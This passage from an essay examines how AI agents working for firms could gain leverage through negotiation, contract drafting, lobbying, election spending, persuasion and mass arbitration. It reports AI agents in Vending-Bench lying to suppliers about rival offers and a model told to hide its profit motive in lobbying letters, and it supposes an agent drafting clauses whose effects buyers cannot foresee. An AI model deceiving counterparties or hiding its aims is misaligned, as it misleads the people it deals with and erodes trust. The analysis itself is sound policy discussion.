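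In these experiments, patience was just a number in the prompt, so a firm in a hurry could still tell its agent to bargain as if delay didn't matter. An honest agent could then say that its instructions were to wait, but not that the firm was in no hurry.

### Alternatives and information

A negotiator also does better with a good alternative deal, although a mediocre one may not help. Rasmusen (2001), in notes on Rubinstein's paper, points to work by John Sutton and Avner Shaked on players who can leave for another deal. Suppose a buyer and a seller stand to gain $100 between them and would split it evenly. If the seller could gain $30 by selling to someone else, the split would stay the same, because she wouldn't give up $50 to get $30. If she could gain $70 elsewhere, the buyer would have to match it.

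AI agents are well suited to finding rare good alternatives, because asking around takes them so little effort. Suppose suppliers' quotes are spread evenly between $80 and $120. The lowest of three quotes will average $90, and the lowest of 39 will average $81. Few people would collect 36 more quotes to save $9, but an agent could do it for every item a firm buys. The agents that lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench made up better offers from elsewhere, but an honest agent could often get a real one by asking more suppliers.

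Knowing the other side's situation should also help. An agent that learned from public shipping records that a supplier's warehouse was full could hold out for a discount. But current models use such information poorly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side cared about. The agents understood this and often gave the other side what it wanted, but didn't consistently ask for something valuable in return. Opening offers influenced the final deals more than either side's priorities did.

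Models also give information away. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told buyer agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary. Many revealed them as soon as the seller asked, and some then paid more than the list price. Those models are now old, but an honest agent has particular reason to learn discretion, because it can't protect a private figure by misleading the other side.

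Patience, alternatives and information only affect how the two sides divide the gains from a deal. Nobody who understands an offer has to accept one that leaves them worse off than walking away. This limit doesn't depend on humans being slow, and it is strong wherever there are other buyers and sellers. It is much weaker against the owner of a bottleneck, such as the only bridge across a river, because people who refuse the owner's terms have no good alternative. It also fails when people don't understand what they are agreeing to.

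### What a negotiator may leave unsaid

American law usually lets a negotiator stay silent. The classic case is *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). During the War of 1812, a British blockade had pushed down the price of tobacco in New Orleans. In February 1815, a merchant named Hector Organ learned that the war was over and bought a large quantity of tobacco before the news spread. The seller asked whether he had heard anything that might affect the price, and Organ apparently didn't answer. The price soon rose by 30 to 50 percent.

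Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the Supreme Court that Organ had no duty to share the news. He thought it would be hard to limit such a duty where the information was "equally accessible to both parties". But he added that neither side may say or do anything to mislead the other, and the Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had done so.

The law treats half-truths differently from silence. In *Kannavos v. Annino* (1969), the owner of a house in Springfield, Massachusetts, advertised the income from its apartments without mentioning that the zoning rules didn't allow apartments there. The state's highest court let the buyer undo the purchase, even though he could have looked up the rules himself. An agent can decline to discuss a subject, but if it starts to answer, it has to say enough to avoid creating a false impression.

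Trustees must volunteer what they know to the people whose money they manage, and in many states home sellers must disclose serious hidden defects. A buyer who notices an obvious mistake, such as a price missing a zero, usually can't hold the seller to it.

Lying about other offers can be fraud, although the law allows negotiators to bluff about the price they would accept. In a 1952 Massachusetts case, *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.*, a landlord falsely told a tenant that someone else had offered $10,000 a year for the premises. The tenant agreed to pay that much, and the court held that he could sue.

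### Terms that anyone can read and nobody can foresee

Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract that is too unfair, which lawyers call unconscionable. The best-known case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Ora Lee Williams, who was raising seven children on a government payment of $218 a month, had bought household goods on credit from a store in Washington, D.C. Under its contracts, she didn't fully own anything until she had paid for everything. She had paid about $1,400 of $1,800 when she missed payments on a stereo, and the store tried to repossess purchases dating back to 1957.

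Judge J. Skelly Wright said that an unconscionable contract generally combines "an absence of meaningful choice" with terms that unreasonably favour the other side. He sent the case back for the trial court to apply this test. Courts usually require both the process and the terms to be unfair, though many will accept less unfairness in one if there is more in the other.

Suppose the software firm's agent offers dentists its bookkeeping program free for ten years. In return, when a dentist retires, the firm may buy the practice by matching the highest offer. The contract states this plainly on the first page. Dentists like the clause because they expect to get the full price either way. But the agent has worked out that other buyers won't pay to inspect a practice if the firm can always match their bid. With few bidders, the firm will buy hundreds of practices cheaply.

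Experienced lawyers already know that a right to match discourages other bidders. A superhuman drafter might find clauses whose effects no lawyer would foresee. The table shows how American courts would probably treat such a clause today.

| Doctrine | What the dentist would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and half-truths | The firm said something false or misleading | The clause stands, unless the agent explained it selectively |
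| Duty to disclose | The dentist had a special reason to rely on the firm | The clause stands in an ordinary sale, but may fail if the program also gives financial advice |
| Mistake | The dentist was wrong about a fact at the time of signing | The clause stands, because a poor prediction doesn't count |
| Duress | The firm made an improper threat | The clause stands |
| Unconscionability | Both the process and the terms were unfair at the time of signing | The clause probably stands, since it was easy to see and other programs were on sale |
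| Unexpected terms in standard forms | The firm had reason to think the dentist would have refused if they had known the term was there | The clause probably stands, because the dentist did know |

Under most of these doctrines, the test is whether people could read the terms and refuse them. This assumes that someone who reads a clause can roughly work out what it will do, which depends on the drafter having human limits as much as the reader. Marshall's phrase about equal access has the same weakness, because anyone could look up the facts behind the agent's prediction but only the agent could draw the conclusion from them.

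The doctrine in the last row comes closest to covering the problem. American courts have applied it mainly to insurance policies, but they could extend it from terms people didn't know about to effects people couldn't foresee. The agent's own forecast would be good evidence of what the firm had reason to think.

European consumer law already goes further. In *Kásler v. OTP Jelzálogbank* (2014), a Hungarian couple had taken out a mortgage in Swiss francs. The bank used one exchange rate to set the size of the loan and a less favourable one for the repayments. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a consumer must be able to assess a term's economic consequences, so plain wording alone is not enough. A drafter who predicted those consequences and didn't disclose them would have trouble meeting that requirement. The rule protects only consumers, so it wouldn't help a dentist signing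 for a business.

Legislators could instead require agents to disclose what they expect a contract to do. That would help people on the other side of the contract, but it would also reduce the reward for good forecasts, as Grossman and Stiglitz's argument about market prices suggests. A narrower rule might require agents to disclose only the effects they expect from the contract's own terms, and let them keep forecasts about prices or the weather private.

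### An agent on each side

The dentist can use an agent too. For a few cents, it could read the clause, predict that it would deter other bidders and suggest removing it. Today a dentist signing up for a bookkeeping program wouldn't pay a lawyer to do this. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect firms to compete to supply such agents, and if everyone could use a good one, small buyers might be better protected than they are now. Agents on both sides can already make binding deals, because nearly every American state has adopted a 1999 model law that lets computer programs form a contract even if no person has reviewed its terms.

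Project Deal and other experiments suggest that how much an agent gains by bargaining depends on how much better it negotiates than its counterpart. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest negotiators that Zhu and colleagues tested. Weaker models buying from it paid 1 to 2 percent more than it paid when it bargained against itself, and weaker models selling to it accepted 7 to 14 percent less.

Even 2 percent can be a lot for a business. Suppose a firm sells goods for $1 million a year and spends $950,000, leaving a profit of $50,000. If a better agent gets it 2 percent more on every sale and saves it 2 percent on every purchase, with no change in the quantities, its profit rises to $89,000. In most markets, competition would take away part of this gain, but the firm could reinvest whatever it kept, as Alcoa did.

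Liang and Xu found that a stronger model doesn't always win. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, whether buying or selling. But Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to the flagships of the other two companies. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer sped up the deals without changing how the gains were split. So a rich firm can't necessarily get a better split by spending more on computing, at least if its opponent can rent the same model. It would have an advantage if it had a strong model that nobody else could use.

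People normally replace an adviser who gets them bad deals, but Project Deal's participants couldn't tell when their agents were doing so. A seller who got $38 for a bicycle couldn't see that the same bicycle sold for $65 in another market. Independent testers could publish scores for bargaining agents, as Andon Labs does for agents that run vending machines. A single score might mislead, though, because Qwen3-Max did badly as a seller but was competitive as a buyer.

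Equally good agents wouldn't give the parties equal bargaining power either. In Rubinstein's model both players reason perfectly, and the more patient one still gets 92 percent. The weaker party also needs an agent that is on its side. Dentists might well ask the bookkeeping program whether to sign, since it has more information about their finances than any other adviser. A program that gave that advice would be acting for two parties with opposite interests. Lawyers generally can't represent two such clients without informed consent from both, and in some cases not even then.

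## Lobbying and campaign money: the 2004 tax holiday

An agent has to bargain within existing law unless its company pays to change that law, as the software firm did when it funded the ballot measure on data centres. Political spending can look very profitable. In the best-known case, American multinationals spent about $283 million on lobbying and won a tax cut that one estimate valued at $62.5 billion.

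### How the companies got their tax holiday

In 2004 the United States taxed its companies on their worldwide profits at rates of up to 35 percent. But a company generally owed no US tax on foreign profits until it brought them home, so many companies left the money abroad and asked Congress for a lower rate.

Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, describe how a trade dispute gave lobbyists an opportunity. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal. In March 2004 the European Union began charging a 5 percent tariff on the affected goods, and planned to raise it by one percentage point every month. Repealing the subsidy would save the US Treasury about $50 billion, and lobbyists had many proposals for spending it.

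More than fifty multinationals, including Apple, Intel and the drug maker Eli Lilly, formed a coalition to lobby for a tax holiday on foreign profits. Exporters with little money abroad lobbied for tax relief on American manufacturing instead. Congress gave both groups what they wanted. Companies had one year to bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent, and 843 of them brought back $312 billion.

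Supporters of the holiday said it would create American jobs. The law required companies to invest the money they brought home in the United States and banned them from spending it on share buybacks or executive pay. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Repatriating Offshore Funds* (2011) reports that the 15 companies that brought home the most money then cut 20,931 American jobs and increased their buybacks. Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes, in *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*, estimate that each extra dollar brought home was associated with 60 to 92 cents more in payouts to shareholders. Companies could easily get around the ban by using the foreign money for investments they had already planned and spending the cash this freed on buybacks. An honest agent could also have lobbied for the holiday, but it couldn't have promised jobs it didn't expect.

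### $220 for every dollar

Researchers can rarely measure what a company gains from lobbying on taxes, because tax returns are confidential. But companies that used the 2004 tax holiday reported in their audited accounts how much foreign profit they had brought home. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) used those figures in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* to calculate a return of more than $220 for every dollar spent on lobbying.

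The economics blogger mjperry (2009) reproduces the University of Kansas researchers' summary of their method in *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%*. The researchers found usable accounts for 476 companies, 93 of which had lobbied for the holiday. Those 93 companies spent $282.7 million on lobbying and brought home $208 billion. They saved nearly 30 cents in tax on each dollar they brought home, a total of about $62.5 billion. Eli Lilly alone spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009), a University of Kansas press release.

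The $62.5 billion probably overstates what the companies gained, because it assumes that they would otherwise have paid the full rate on all of this money. Congress's tax analysts expected companies to bring back only about $100 billion without the holiday, and they estimated that the Treasury would lose $3.3 billion over ten years. The companies had never intended to pay the full tax on the rest, so their gain was being able to use that cash in the United States, which was worth less than the tax.

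The ratio also gives lobbying all the credit for the law. A better measure of the return is

(rise in the chance of success × value of success) ÷ cost of lobbying

The return was about $220 per dollar only if the holiday had no chance without lobbying and was certain with it. If lobbying raised the chance from 60 to 70 percent, the return was about $22 per dollar. A single company's return could be much lower. Eli Lilly paid for 3 percent of the lobbying. If its share raised the chance of success by one percentage point, it could expect to gain $20 million, or a little over $2 for each dollar spent. It would have got the same tax rate if it had left the lobbying to others. The 383 companies that didn't lobby saved about $27 billion, calculated the same way as the $62.5 billion.

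The holiday is also not a typical piece of lobbying. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor (2009) that nobody knows whether the return is normal, because the benefits of lobbying are usually impossible to estimate. Failed lobbying produces no tax saving to measure. In 2011 many of the same interests campaigned for a second holiday, with what Reuters called "an army of lobbyists", and Congress turned them down. In 2017 Congress taxed the foreign profits at 8 to 15.5 percent, whether or not companies brought them home.

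Later estimates are much lower. Companies with the most money abroad had the most reason to lobby, and Chen and colleagues tried to separate this incentive from the effect of lobbying itself. They used the politics of the member of Congress each company had historically given the most money to. A company with a conservative ally needed to lobby less for a tax cut, because the ally already favoured one. They found that an extra dollar of lobbying was associated with about $32 in tax savings for the median company, and they regard this as an upper bound. Even this figure is hard to interpret as a return on lobbying, because companies that hadn't lobbied could also get the low rate.

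Stock prices can be used to value all of a company's lobbying, including the failures. In January 2006 the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribing politicians, and investors expected lobbyists to lose influence. Borisov, Goldman and Gupta (2014), in *The corporate value of (corrupt) lobbying*, found that a company lost about $1.2 million in market value for each extra $100,000 it had spent on lobbying over the previous three years. If the scandal destroyed only part of the lobbying's value, each dollar spent was worth at least $12. But they also found signs that some of the value came from unethical practices, which an honest agent couldn't use. *How Does Lobbying Regulation Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* (2020) examined a 2007 law that tightened the rules on lobbyists and, after allowing for other differences between companies, found no significant difference in stock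 performance between those that lobbied and those that didn't, although the heaviest lobbyists did worst.

### Why there is so little money in politics

If lobbying returned even $12 per dollar, companies should spend far more on it. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, similarly asked why interest groups didn't give more to campaigns if donations bought policy. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 federal elections, while the government spent nearly $1.8 trillion that year.

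Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that donations mostly don't buy policy. They found that individuals, rather than special interests, gave most of the money, and that people gave more as their incomes rose, much as they spend more on hobbies. Only about one in four earlier studies had found that donations changed how legislators voted. When the researchers accounted for differences between legislators and their districts, they found little relationship between donations and votes. Oil companies, for example, give to legislators from oil states who would have supported them anyway.

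Votes are only the last stage of making a law, though, and a donor might care more about getting a clause into a bill, which requires talking to someone in Congress. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donations help people get such meetings. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who had given money to campaigns. It told a random subset of the offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents.

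According to Election Law Blog, the member of Congress or chief of staff came to the meeting in 2.4 percent of offices that didn't know about the donations and 12.5 percent of offices that did. These percentages represent only about a dozen meetings, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the donor label probably caused it because offices were assigned at random. In their summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman write that the visitors were ordinary donors whom the staff had never heard of. They didn't test whether the meetings changed any policy.

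Access to legislators is scarce because they have little time and few staff. According to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, legislators favour people who can offer electoral support or useful information. An AI agent could work out how each clause of a bill would affect a legislator's district, and do so for very little money, but this would not give a committee chair more time to hear from it. In this case, a human limit restricts political influence and so protects the public. If congressional staff let AI systems read letters and draft amendments, a persuasive agent could influence legislation without taking much of anyone's time.

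### Do the rich get the laws they want?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied policy outcomes instead of spending in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policies and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. They compared the views of people with middle incomes, people at the 90th income percentile and organised interest groups.

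Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a change about 45 percent of the time when four in five affluent people supported it, and 18 percent of the time when only one in five did. After they allowed for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the views of average citizens seemed to make almost no difference.

Critics argue that the data can't support such a strong conclusion. Middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell whose opinion the government is following. Omar Bashir showed in 2015 that the statistical method could make average citizens look powerless even if they had influence. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017 that the majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the policies. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of those, and middle-income people on 47 percent.

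People at the 90th percentile are also far less wealthy than billionaires, so the study provides little evidence about the very rich. Its strongest finding may be how hard policy is to change, since most proposals failed even with overwhelming support from the affluent. This falls far short of Lessig's claim, on which Pistono and Yampolskiy relied, that a tiny minority can consistently get its way.

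### What an AI-run company could do

The First Amendment protects political speech and petitioning the government, so American law mostly regulates lobbying by making people disclose it. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies and lobbying firms that pass a modest threshold must register their lobbyists and report what they spend.

The Act defines a lobbyist as an individual who is paid to contact officials more than once and who spends at least a fifth of their working time for the client on lobbying. This definition depends on lobbying taking up people's time. If an AI agent wrote to every office in Congress and an employee spent ten minutes a day approving the letters, the company might, on a literal reading, employ no lobbyist and have nothing to register. Courts or Congress could easily close this gap, but nobody has tested it yet.

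Election spending has stricter rules. Companies may not give money to candidates for Congress. They can set up a political action committee, or PAC, but its money must come from voluntary gifts by people such as employees and shareholders. The company can't repay those people, because the law bans donations in someone else's name. The same ban would stop an agent from passing its company's money through a hundred hired donors.

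The Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) that companies may spend unlimited amounts on their own advertising for or against candidates. It reasoned that spending a candidate doesn't control is unlikely to work as a bribe. A lower court soon extended this to groups that pool such money, known as super PACs, which can take unlimited sums from companies but must name their donors. Certain non-profit groups can also buy political advertising, usually without publicly naming their donors. An American company that let an AI agent make all its decisions would still be an American company, so it could probably use all these routes, although courts haven't yet decided such a case.

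Foreign citizens and companies may not spend money on American elections. A foreign company's American subsidiary may do so with money it earns in the United States, but only if American citizens or permanent residents make the decisions. An AI agent has no nationality, so a foreign-owned company would need humans to make these decisions. A company owned by Americans faces no equivalent rule.

Bribery law forbids trading money for an official act. A donor may give to a legislator in the hope that she will vote a certain way, but the two cannot legally agree to exchange the money for her vote. The ban does not cover access. The Supreme Court wrote in *Citizens United* that "ingratiation and access, in any event, are not corruption." In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), a governor of Virginia had accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman and arranged meetings for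 him with state officials. The Court threw out the governor's conviction because arranging a meeting is not, by itself, an official act.

| Route | Open to an AI-run American company? | Where it needs a human |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to legislators | Yes | Any human lobbyists must register, and the agent's own status is unclear |
| Independent advertising about candidates | Yes, without limit | Americans must decide if the company is foreign-owned |
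| Giving to a super PAC | Yes, without limit, unless it holds federal contracts | The super PAC needs a treasurer to sign its reports |
| Giving to candidates for Congress | No | Individuals may give $3,500 of their own money per election |
| Funding a ballot measure | Yes, under state rules | Someone usually has to sign the filings |
| Paying for a vote or other official act | No | A human name would not make it legal |

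Members of the European Commission may meet only lobbyists who have joined a public register, which lists their clients and budgets. EU member states set most of the rules on political donations. France bans companies from funding parties and candidates, while Germany allows it. Since October 2025, political advertisements across the EU have had to carry a label showing who paid for them. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU instead of complying. An AI-run company would therefore find it harder to influence elections with money in France than in the United States, but it could still send well-prepared briefings to officials in Brussels.

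### AI as a lobbyist

In the first published attempt to automate lobbying, *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) gave an OpenAI model a bill's summary and a company's description of its business, and asked whether the bill was relevant to the company. The model was right in 75.1 percent of 485 cases. Always answering "no" would have been right in 70.9 percent, or about 20 fewer cases. An OpenAI model from earlier the same year was right in only 52.2 percent.

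The model also wrote letters to the bills' sponsors. On behalf of the drug company Alkermes, it enthusiastically supported a bill to lower drug prices. Nay then told it to seek changes that would raise the company's profits, and to hide that this was the aim. The next letter asked the government to consider research costs when it set prices. An agent with a strict honesty constraint couldn't hide the aim, but it could make the same request and admit that Alkermes would benefit. Legislators expect companies to lobby for themselves, so the admission might do little to weaken the request.

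Companies such as FiscalNote and Quorum now sell lobbyists AI tools that track and summarise bills. Political campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, which bears more directly on election results.

### AI against debating champions

The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, either an AI system or a human, and rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

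| Human opponents | Their preparation and rewards | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | £10 bonus for the top tenth | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice, prizes up to £1,000 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, £140 an hour | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | Chose the issues, eight hours of paid research, prizes up to £1,000 | 4.6 |
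| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours studying the AI that beat them | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters against a slowed-down AI | As above | 0.0 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points, compared with 8 for the debaters before coaching. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of humans.

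The AI's longer, faster replies, shown in the last row of the table, may explain why it won. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims also persuaded more.

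Participants were little better than chance at noticing false claims, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. An honest agent might therefore lose little by sticking to the truth, as long as it had enough true things to say. But the people reading 37 true claims in a quarter of an hour may have had no time to think of objections, and a ban on lying wouldn't prevent this.

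In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift.

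Two points could still decide a close election if enough people had the conversation. A million 14-minute conversations would take 130 canvassers a year, while copies of an AI agent could hold them all in one evening. It would be harder to get a million people to chat about politics for that long. The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who talked to strangers, and a friend, doctor or politician they trusted might have been more persuasive than the debaters. An agent could admit to being an AI, since labels on AI-written messages haven't so far made them less persuasive.

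If both sides in an election rented equally good agents, their efforts might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the agents would still have power, because they could decide which positions their systems argue for.

### Crypto and AI money in elections

Super PACs funded by technology companies and investors show what concentrated money can do when people do the persuading. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on congressional elections. About $40 million went to defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and most of the advertising never mentioned cryptocurrency. Brown lost, and the next summer Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted, though President Trump wanted it too.

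AI investors copied this plan. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes state regulation of AI, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026). A rival group, Public First, wants stricter regulation and got half of its $80 million from Anthropic. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that one of Leading the Future's first advertisements praised a Texas candidate as a "Trump conservative" and didn't mention AI. The press release announcing the advertisement included the usual notice of who had paid (Leading the Future, 2025). An honest agent could run the same advertisement, since everything in it might be true.

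The network's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. The attack initially helped him. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores had been far from the front of a crowded field until the industry made him famous. He still lost the primary in June 2026, even though Public First had spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him.

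Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost in November, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. They included Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a strongly Republican state. She lost even though two linked committees had spent $4.8 million on her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of the 41 had safe seats and would have won anyway.

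Other rich donors fared no better. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who then lost nearly every statewide race. Fairshake spent $166 million nationwide and did badly. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio, partly by campaigning against data centres.

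Money seems to have the most influence in primaries, where few people vote and many don't know the candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. By the general elections, the industry had become unpopular. Two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do more harm than good, and candidates could win votes by pointing out who was paying for their opponents' advertising.

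This backlash restrains rich donors and doesn't depend on humans being slow, but it works only if voters know where the money comes from. Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that can run advertisements on political issues without naming its donors. Voters would also learn from disclosures only which company had paid, not that an AI agent had chosen the candidates. An agent could avoid attention by working on questions that few voters follow and nobody spends $15 million to contest, such as how quickly a county must approve a data centre.

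A super PAC can also influence legislators it never attacks. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of the technology industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation. After Bores's defeat, legislators considering a similar law know that sponsoring it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising. An agent could announce in advance that its company would fund the opponent of anyone who voted for a certain bill. The announcement would be honest, and generally lawful if the agent didn't ask for a deal. Whether it broke a rule against coercion would depend on how the agent's designers had defined coercion.

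## Lawsuits and filings in bulk: the DoorDash arbitrations

An agent can use existing legal rights even if it can't change the law. Anyone may sue, object to a permit or ask for public records, and someone else then has to spend time and money responding. In 2019 a law firm filed arbitration claims for thousands of people who delivered food for DoorDash. The company soon faced nearly $12 million in fees, before anyone had heard a claim.

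### How DoorDash came to owe the fees

DoorDash treated its couriers as independent contractors, who lack many of the rights of employees. Its contract required them to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and banned class actions, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same complaint. Such clauses usually protect a company well, because a claim worth a few hundred dollars rarely justifies hiring a lawyer.

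Judge William Alsup described the dispute in a 2020 order in *Abernathy v. DoorDash, Inc.*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In August and September 2019 the law firm, Keller Lenkner, followed the contract and filed 6,250 separate demands with the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the body that the contract named. Under the AAA's rules, each courier owed $300 and the company owed $1,900 per case. The couriers paid more than $1.2 million. DoorDash said the filings had significant deficiencies and paid nothing, so the AAA closed the files.

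DoorDash also began requiring couriers to click through a new contract before they could sign in for work. The contract moved disputes to a different arbitration body. That body had written a procedure for mass claims after DoorDash's lawyers approached it, and had let them comment on the drafts. When the couriers' lawyers went to court, DoorDash said that couriers could opt out of the new terms.

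In February 2020 Alsup ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with the 5,010 couriers who had signed declarations that they had accepted the original contract. He turned down another 869, whose lawyers had supplied only vaguer statements. DoorDash had asked him to wait for a class settlement in another case, even though its own contract banned class actions. "This hypocrisy will not be blessed," he wrote. He did not decide whether the couriers were employees.

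Other companies faced the same tactic. Uber told investors in 2019 that settling most of about 60,000 drivers' arbitration claims would cost $146 million to $170 million, or at least $2,400 a driver.

### Why numbers give leverage

Suppose N people file claims, and each claim costs the company c to answer, whether or not it has any merit. A company that is certain to win every case still saves money by accepting any settlement S for which

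S < N × c

For DoorDash, N × c was 5,010 × $1,900, or about $9.5 million. Settling for $8 million would have been cheaper than winning.

If the claims might succeed, the company should be willing to pay more:

S < N × (c + p × A)

Suppose each courier's claim had an even chance of succeeding (p = 0.5) and the average award (A) was $1,000. The claims would be worth about $2.5 million, but DoorDash would have saved money by paying anything up to $12 million to settle them, because answering them would have cost another $9.5 million. An honest agent with sound claims would gain the same leverage from this cost as a dishonest one with worthless claims.

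By this arithmetic, a single courier could also demand up to $2,400 for a claim worth $500. But a company can afford to fight a few cases to discourage others, and a lawyer can't afford to prepare a case for a share of $500. A law firm with thousands of clients can spread the cost of one legal argument over all of them. An AI agent might make even a single claim worth filing.

The leverage also depends on timing. Settling doesn't get back the fees a company has already paid, so only future costs pressure it to settle.

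An agent that couldn't lie would need the consent of real people with real complaints. Alsup warned Keller Lenkner that it would have to reimburse DoorDash if it had claimed to represent couriers who hadn't authorised it. In 2019 people found the clients and collected their declarations, and about one in seven of the claims before Alsup failed over missing details. An agent could interview thousands of couriers in a day and notice incomplete forms.

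### How the arbitration bodies changed their rules

The American Arbitration Association issued its first rules for mass filings in 2021, according to the law firm Labaton. The current version, *Mass Arbitration Supplementary Rules* (2024), applies when coordinated lawyers bring 25 or more similar claims. The lawyers must affirm that the information in each claim is true to the best of their knowledge. A "process arbitrator" can settle procedural disputes for the whole group, such as whether the claimants have met the filing requirements, before other arbitrators consider the individual claims.

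The timing of the company's payments changed the most. The table applies the American Arbitration Association's *Employment/Workplace Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2024) to a group the size of the one Alsup sent to arbitration.

| Stage | Company's fee | Total for 5,010 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | $8,125 for the whole group | $8,125 |
| Claims go forward individually | $325 per claim, falling in steps to $100 | $0.9 million |
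| Choosing arbitrators | $1,100 per claim | $5.5 million |
| Scheduling hearings | $750 per claim | $3.8 million |

If every claim reached a hearing, the company would owe about $10.1 million, slightly more than DoorDash's $9.5 million, and would also have to pay the arbitrators. But it can now contest the paperwork for $8,125 before the larger fees are due. The new schedule therefore weakens the threat from badly prepared claims much more than the threat from sound ones.

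Most claims still settle before anyone rules on them. The American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration in Transition* covers 1,393 employment claims that had passed the procedural stage and closed in 2025. About 70 percent settled, mostly before the AAA had appointed an arbitrator, and about 7 percent ended in a ruling. The AAA suggests parties may be settling to avoid the cost of arbitrators, though it also thinks early rulings may help them settle.

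The claims can still be worth money. Judging by the totals in the American Arbitration Association's *2024 Mass Arbitration Infographic* (2025), 23 of the 51 employment rulings in 2024 awarded money, with an average award of $124,603. But claims that reach a ruling are probably not typical.

JAMS, the AAA's main competitor, adopted its own procedures in May 2024, as Cole, Newby and colleagues explain in *JAMS Issues New Rules for Mass Arbitrations*. The National Law Review's *2025 Mass Arbitration Year in Review* (2025), written by a law firm that defends companies, describes a case in which JAMS merged over 100,000 identical privacy claims against an entertainment company into a single arbitration. One firm had brought the claims, and the filing fees could have exceeded $12 million. A federal appeals court let the decision to merge them stand.

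A company can also refuse to pay the fees. After Elon Musk bought Twitter and laid off nearly three quarters of its staff, thousands of former employees filed arbitration claims with JAMS. Twitter paid its share of the fees for months, then insisted that the employees pay half, and JAMS would not appoint arbitrators until the fees were paid. One former employee paid $5,000 to have an arbitrator decide who should pay. He won, but Twitter denied that the decision applied to anyone else.

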